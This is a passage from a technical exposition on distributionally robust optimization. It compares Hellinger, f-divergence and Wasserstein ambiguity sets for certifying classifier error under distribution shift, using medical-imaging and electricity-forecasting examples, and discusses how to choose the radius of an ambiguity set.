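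A new kind of input changes both things at once. If hospital B uses a stain that hospital A never used, the familiar slides lose weight and some mass appears where there was none. Hellinger balls allow this, but several other f-divergence balls don't. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, split an f-divergence into one part for reweighted data and one for new data:

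$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\int f\Big(\frac{q}{p}\Big)\,p\,dz+f'_\infty\cdot Q(\text{data that never occur under }P),\qquad f'_\infty=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{f(t)}{t}.$$

For the Hellinger distance $f'_\infty$ is 1, so the adversary can put some probability on new data. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence it is infinite, so a ball of any finite radius excludes a distribution in which even one slide in a million is new. The Hellinger ball, however, treats all new data alike. Putting probability on a slide with a slightly unfamiliar tint uses as much of the radius as putting the same probability on a photograph of a cat. A Wasserstein ball distinguishes the two if the analyst has a sensible distance between images.

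### What each side objects to in the other

Kumar and colleagues overgeneralise when they argue that divergences are unsuitable for out-of-distribution data. They reason that such data, by definition, do not overlap with the original data, so total variation takes its maximum value however small the change. But shifted data can still overlap with the original. Going from 10% to 60% dark slides involves no new slides, and replacing a tenth of the data with something entirely new gives a Hellinger distance of only 0.23.

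But the objection is serious for medical images. In the chest X-ray study described at the start, a network was more than 99.9% accurate at identifying which of two hospital systems had produced an image. If it is that accurate on each system's images, the total variation distance between the two image distributions is at least 0.998, and the Hellinger distance is at least 0.97. Hellinger certificates for a classifier with 5% error are already vacuous at a distance of 0.88.

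Preprocessing may help, because the certificate only has to cover the joint distribution of the model's inputs and the labels. If a preprocessing step removes each scanner's colour cast from the slides, the two hospitals' distributions may be much closer. The certificate then applies to the model with that step included.

Weber and colleagues object that Wasserstein certificates assume a smooth model and become intractable or vacuous for large networks. This objection applies to the certificates they compared with their own, but not to input randomisation, which works for any network. However, the useful versions of input randomisation cover only shifts that a chosen formula describes, whereas a Hellinger certificate covers reweightings without requiring a description of them in advance.

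### Two Gaussian classes and a translation

Weber and colleagues also compared the two kinds of certificate directly, using points in a plane from two equally common classes. Each class is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the classes are centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The shift adds a fixed vector δ to every point, so the second-order Wasserstein distance is $\|\delta\|$, and the Gaussian formula gives a Hellinger distance of $H=\sqrt{1-e^{-\|\delta\|^2/8}}$.

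The models were small networks with ELU activations, and the certified loss was the Jensen–Shannon loss, which never exceeds 1. One series of networks had two hidden layers of varying width, and the other had a varying number of layers of width 4. The two Wasserstein baselines were a certificate by Sinha and colleagues, which uses the smoothness of the loss, and one by Zac Cranko and co-authors, which uses the Lipschitz constant.

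At small shifts all three certificates were close to the ordinary expected loss. As δ grew, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous. Both Wasserstein certificates also loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

The smoothness calculation explains much of this. Weber and colleagues bound the rate of change of the gradient by multiplying limits across layers. If every weight matrix has norm 1, their bound for a network with $k$ layers of weights is

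$$L^*\approx 0.31\,k+0.5.$$

The baseline requires the penalty γ to be at least $L^*$. Its certificate includes the term $\gamma\|\delta\|^2$, so for three layers, where $L^*$ is 1.44, the certificate exceeds 1 once $\|\delta\|$ reaches 0.83, whatever the network does. For ten layers this happens at 0.52. But when the transport cost is squared distance, a penalty of $L^*/2$ is enough to give the adversary's problem a single peak, so some of the baseline's slack comes from requiring a larger γ than necessary.

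The balls also contain different distributions, so one certificate can be lower only because its ball contains no distribution as harmful. This second problem is harder to fix. The table shows how large the effect can be for the classifier that assigns each point to the class on its side of the vertical axis, when δ is a horizontal shift of length 1. It gives the classifier's error rate after the shift and the exact worst-case error rate over each ball just large enough to contain the shifted distribution, with labels fixed when points move.

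| Standard deviation of each class | Error after the shift | Worst case, Hellinger ball | Worst case, second-order Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 36% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0% | almost 100% | 28% |

With the spread that Weber and colleagues used, the Hellinger ball gives the lower figure even against a perfect Wasserstein certificate. With tighter classes the order reverses, because the same translation now leaves almost no overlap. The published ranking may therefore not hold even for translations of other mixtures. (The table gives error rates, so it doesn't reproduce the published curves.)

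### An electricity forecast

A later comparison by Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, had the opposite result. They studied a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. The network had two layers of 128 units and used 96 hourly readings of a building's electricity use to predict the next 24. They shifted the data by adding disturbances to the readings.

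Their own bound replaces the network's internal dynamics with a linear system and computes the largest factor by which that system can amplify a disturbance. They modelled the electricity data as a mixture of Gaussians to calculate the Hellinger bound, which was usable only for shifts up to about 0.35 kW and was much looser than theirs within that range. Their bound stayed finite for all the shifts they tested, up to 2.55 kW.

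This is good evidence that a Hellinger certificate can stop being informative at small disturbances when every reading moves, but weaker evidence for the alternative. Termehchi and colleagues fitted the linear system to the network's states on test data. Their bound was never below the measured change in their experiments, but it isn't a certificate because it doesn't allow for the error of that approximation. It also covers only additive disturbances of limited size, whereas the Hellinger ball contains many other shifts. The Hellinger bound needs a cap on the loss, but the network's loss was squared error, which has no upper limit, and they don't report the cap. A different cap would change the Hellinger curve.

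Both comparisons used translations. A test that changed only the class frequencies would have been equally uninformative, because a Wasserstein ball with fixed labels doesn't contain that shift and the test would have favoured the Hellinger bound.

### Allowing both movement and reweighting

A real move between hospitals probably changes the mix of patients and the look of the slides. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) introduced a measure that covers both. To get from $P$ to $Q$, the adversary first reweights $P$ into an intermediate distribution η and then moves η onto $Q$. The measure is the lowest total cost of the two steps:

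$$D_f^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_{\eta}\big\{D_f(\eta\,\|\,P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\},$$

where $D_f$ is an f-divergence and $C$ is the least average transport cost. Skipping either step is allowed, so the ball of radius $r$ contains both the f-divergence ball and the transport ball of that radius.

Suppose a classifier makes no errors, a tenth of the slides can reach the decision boundary at a transport cost of 0.1, and the rest can't reach it. The adversary's budget is 0.05, and $D_f$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An adversary who can only reweight causes no errors, while one who can only move data causes 10% errors and leaves most of the budget unused. An adversary who can do both first raises the share of vulnerable slides to 18.3%, which uses 0.032 of the budget, and then moves all of them with the remaining 0.018, so the error rate is 18.3%.

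The dual formula combines the two earlier ones. Let $\varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z')-\lambda c(z,z')\}$ be the penalised loss from the Wasserstein case, and $f^*$ the convex conjugate from the f-divergence case. Then

$$\sup_{D_f^c(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0,\;\lambda_0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda_0+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\varphi_\lambda(Z)-\lambda_0}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

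Undoing the adversary's steps one at a time shows that the right side is an upper bound. Moving η onto $Q$ gives an expected loss of at most $\mathbb{E}_\eta[\varphi_\lambda]+\lambda C(\eta,Q)$, as in the Wasserstein proof. For the reweighting step, if $t$ is the density ratio of η to $P$, the definition of $f^*$ gives $t\,(\varphi_\lambda-\lambda_0)\le\lambda f(t)+\lambda f^*\big((\varphi_\lambda-\lambda_0)/\lambda\big)$ at every data point. Averaging over $P$ bounds $\mathbb{E}_\eta[\varphi_\lambda]$, and the terms $\lambda C(\eta,Q)$ and $\lambda\mathbb{E}_P[f(t)]$ add up to at most $\lambda r$.

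For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best $\lambda_0$ has a closed form, which leaves

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\varphi_\lambda(Z)/\lambda}\big]\big\}.$$

In the example, this is lowest at λ ≈ 1.25, where it is again 18.3%. For a neural network, $\varphi_\lambda$ is as hard to compute as before.

The combined radius takes more judgement to set than a radius on transport cost or divergence alone, because it limits the sum of the two. Doubling the transport cost penalises moving outcomes more heavily relative to reweighting them, so the analyst has to choose the relative weight of the two terms as well as the radius.

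So far, the evidence for these sets comes from using them in training. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* reports that adding them to existing adversarial training methods improved results against AutoAttack by 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100. These gains are small, and they don't measure robustness over the combined set because AutoAttack applies a separate budget to each image.

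Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove that training on a sample approximates training on the true distribution. Let $V(P)$ be the lowest worst-case risk that any model in the class achieves over the ball of fixed radius $r$ around $P$, and $V(\hat P_n)$ the same quantity around the sample. For transport balls and losses between 0 and $M$,

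$$\Pr\big(V(P)-V(\hat P_n)\ge 2D_n+t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2/M^2},$$

and the same holds with the sign of the difference reversed. $D_n$ measures the complexity of the model class and shrinks to zero under suitable conditions. The result covers costs that earlier theorems left out, such as one that lets each input move freely within a distance δ and charges only for movement beyond it.

For combined sets, the theorem requires a finite number of classes. $D_n$ gives way to a different complexity term, and the probability of failure becomes

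$$e^{-2nt^2/M^2}+e^{-2nt^2/(MK)^2}+\sum_y e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2},$$

where $K$ depends on the divergence, $p_y$ is the frequency of class $y$ and $p_0$ is a constant. The last sum matters when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes and a million images, each of its terms is at least 0.135 even if $p_0$ is zero, so the sum is at least 135 and the bound is vacuous. A sharper inequality for rare classes might fix this. Like other bounds for whole classes of models, the theorem doesn't produce a usable number for one network.

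Blanchet and colleagues get a similar combination by giving every data point a weight and letting the adversary change the point and its weight together, at a joint transport cost. The weights must average 1. If they must average 1 at each starting point separately, the adversary can move observations but cannot shift mass between them. If only the overall average must be 1, the adversary can also reweight observations. This formulation includes Wasserstein and f-divergence balls as special cases, and its transport plan shows how the adversary changed each observation.

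### Smaller sets from more evidence

A combined ball is larger than either of its parts, so its bound is higher. More information about the shift can make the set smaller. Şen and colleagues consider a small community hospital that has few records but can use those of a large medical centre whose patients differ somewhat. They draw one set around each data source and keep only the distributions that lie in all the sets.

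The worst case over this intersection is never above the worst case over any single set, but computing it is hard. For second-order Wasserstein balls, even deciding whether the intersection is empty is NP-hard when the number of sources and the dimension can both grow. Şen and colleagues therefore compute upper bounds by treating each set separately and linking the sets through a few shared variables. In an experiment where they trained a classifier from noisy moments and histograms, their method roughly halved the gap to the best achievable loss compared with training on a single set. However, the guarantee depends on every set containing the target distribution. If each of five sets has a 2% chance of missing it, the intersection could miss it up to 10% of the time.

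Knowing where the data will change also helps. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the data space into regions and gives each its own transport budget. In an earlier example, distances to the decision boundary were uniform between 0 and 1, and an average budget of 0.02 allowed an error rate of 20%. If half of that budget is assigned to points within 0.5 of the boundary and half to the rest, the adversary can move 14.1% of the data from the near region and 2.0% from the far one, for a total of 16.1%. This lower limit holds only if the shift stays within both regional budgets. Papagoudis and Boskos choose the radii by simulation so that the set contains the true distribution at a target rate over a chosen class of distributions. They leave finite-sample guarantees to later work.

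### Measuring the distance to new data

Hospital B often has many slides before anyone labels them. If only the inputs shift, these slides contain information about the radius, but extracting it is difficult.

Comparing two samples directly is useless for the Hellinger distance, because samples of continuous data are at distance 1 even if they come from the same hospital. The analyst has to model the densities, as Termehchi and colleagues did, and an error in the model becomes an error in the radius. It is simpler to compare a summary, such as average darkness, or to train a network to tell the hospitals apart, but both methods only bound the distance from below. They can prove that a radius is too small, but not that it is large enough, which is what a certificate requires.

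Wasserstein estimates, by contrast, tend to be too large. An analyst can compute the optimal transport plan between two samples, but for the random 100 × 100 images discussed earlier, two samples of a million images would be at least 0.499 apart on average even with no shift. A radius of that size would be safe but too large to be useful.

Paired measurements are much more informative. Suppose a technician scans 200 slides from hospital A on both hospitals' scanners. The pairs form a transport plan, so the average distance within a pair estimates an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance caused by changing scanners. If the average is 0.010 and no slide can change by more than 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 0.015 at 99% confidence. That radius covers the change of scanner for slides like those at hospital A, but not any differences between the two hospitals' patients.

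The Hellinger distance is easy to estimate under label shift because it only requires class frequencies. Suppose 300 of 1,000 cases at the new hospital are diagnosed as tumours, compared with a known 10% at hospital A. The estimated distance is 0.18. At 99% confidence, the tumour share is at most 34.8%, which raises the distance to 0.22. But someone who knows the class frequencies and the error rate in each class can calculate the overall error directly, and for the classifier in the earlier tumour example it is at most 7.5%. A certificate is therefore more useful when the future frequencies are unknown.

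### Past shifts and cross-validation

Before any data arrive from hospital B, the best evidence may be how much earlier hospitals differed. Suppose an auditor has measured the distance from hospital A to 19 others, and B is a random draw from the same population of hospitals. B is as likely as any of the 19 to be the furthest away, so it lies within the largest distance so far with a probability of at least 95%. With only four earlier hospitals, that guarantee falls to 80%. If B adopts a new kind of scanner, the past distances are no longer very informative about it.

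The same argument works for error rates. If the auditor has labels from the 19 hospitals, the highest error rate among them is also an upper bound on B's error rate with 95% probability, without any distance or certificate. The certificate helps when labels are missing, or when B might differ in kind from the earlier hospitals but still lie within a known distance of them.

When data shift over time, the triangle inequality gives a conservative upper bound on the total distance. If the distance between consecutive years is at most 0.1, the distance after three years is at most 0.3. At a Hellinger radius of 0.3, the certificate for the 5% classifier is 37%, compared with 13% after one year, so the hospital has a good reason to collect new labels every year. Şen and colleagues mention a method by Keehan and co-authors (2025) that gives older samples less weight when constructing the Wasserstein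 ball. This moves the centre of the ball towards recent data, but the user still has to choose the radius.

To choose a radius by cross-validation, an engineer trains models with several radii and keeps the radius whose model has the lowest loss on held-out data. If those data come from hospital A, this finds the radius that best protects against sampling error there, but gives no information about a move to hospital B. Holding out a whole hospital at a time is better, because each test then involves a real shift. With five hospitals, though, there are only five such tests, and the engineer has picked the radius that did best on them. That radius is sensible for training, but it isn't evidence that the next hospital lies inside the ball. The distance to that hospital could be far larger than the chosen radius even if the model does well there.

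### Learning the transport cost

The shape of a Wasserstein ball matters as much as its radius. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, learn the transport cost from data. Among all the balls that contain the true distribution with a required probability, they look for the one with the lowest worst-case loss. One of their costs is

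$$c(z,z')=\|A^\top(z-z')\|^p,$$

where the matrix $A$ makes movement dearer in some directions than in others. For a linear loss and $p=1$, doubling the cost of movement in the direction in which the loss rises halves the worst-case increase at a given radius.

The algorithm's lower level finds the best decision for the current matrix, and its upper level adjusts the matrix to lower the worst-case loss while keeping the probability of coverage high enough. Since nobody knows the true distribution, Ohnemus and colleagues estimate this probability with the bootstrap. They repeatedly resample the data with replacement and count how often a new sample lies within the radius of the original one. They tested the method on portfolio optimisation and linear regression.

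This is a reasonable way to devote less of the ball to sampling errors that don't happen, but reusing the learned cost for a later shift would be risky. The upper-level problem favours high transport costs in harmful directions, and the only limit on them is the coverage requirement, which concerns samples from the original distribution. If hospital A's colours hardly vary, the cost of changing colour can become very high without reducing coverage, and a new scanner that changes the colours would fall far outside the ball. For a deployment at B, the cost should reflect how hospitals differ, which requires data from more than one hospital.

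### What happens when the radius is wrong

If the radius is underestimated, the certificate doesn't cover the new hospital, as in the first example, but overestimating it makes the bound too loose to use. For the classifier with 5% error, raising the Hellinger radius from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the error bound from 24% to 66%.

An auditor can avoid committing to one radius by starting from the highest error rate that the hospital would accept. If that is 20%, the two-angle formula can run backwards. The angle for 20% error is 26.6° and the angle for 5% error is 12.9°, which leaves 13.6° for the shift and gives

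$$\rho=\sqrt{1-\cos 13.6^\circ}\approx0.17.$$

With an upper confidence limit of 6.5% on the original error, the radius falls to 0.145. The hospital then has to judge whether its new data could plausibly differ by more than that. If a network can distinguish the two sites with 65% balanced accuracy, for example, the total variation distance is at least 0.3 and the Hellinger distance is at least 0.21, so the certificate at 0.145 doesn't apply.
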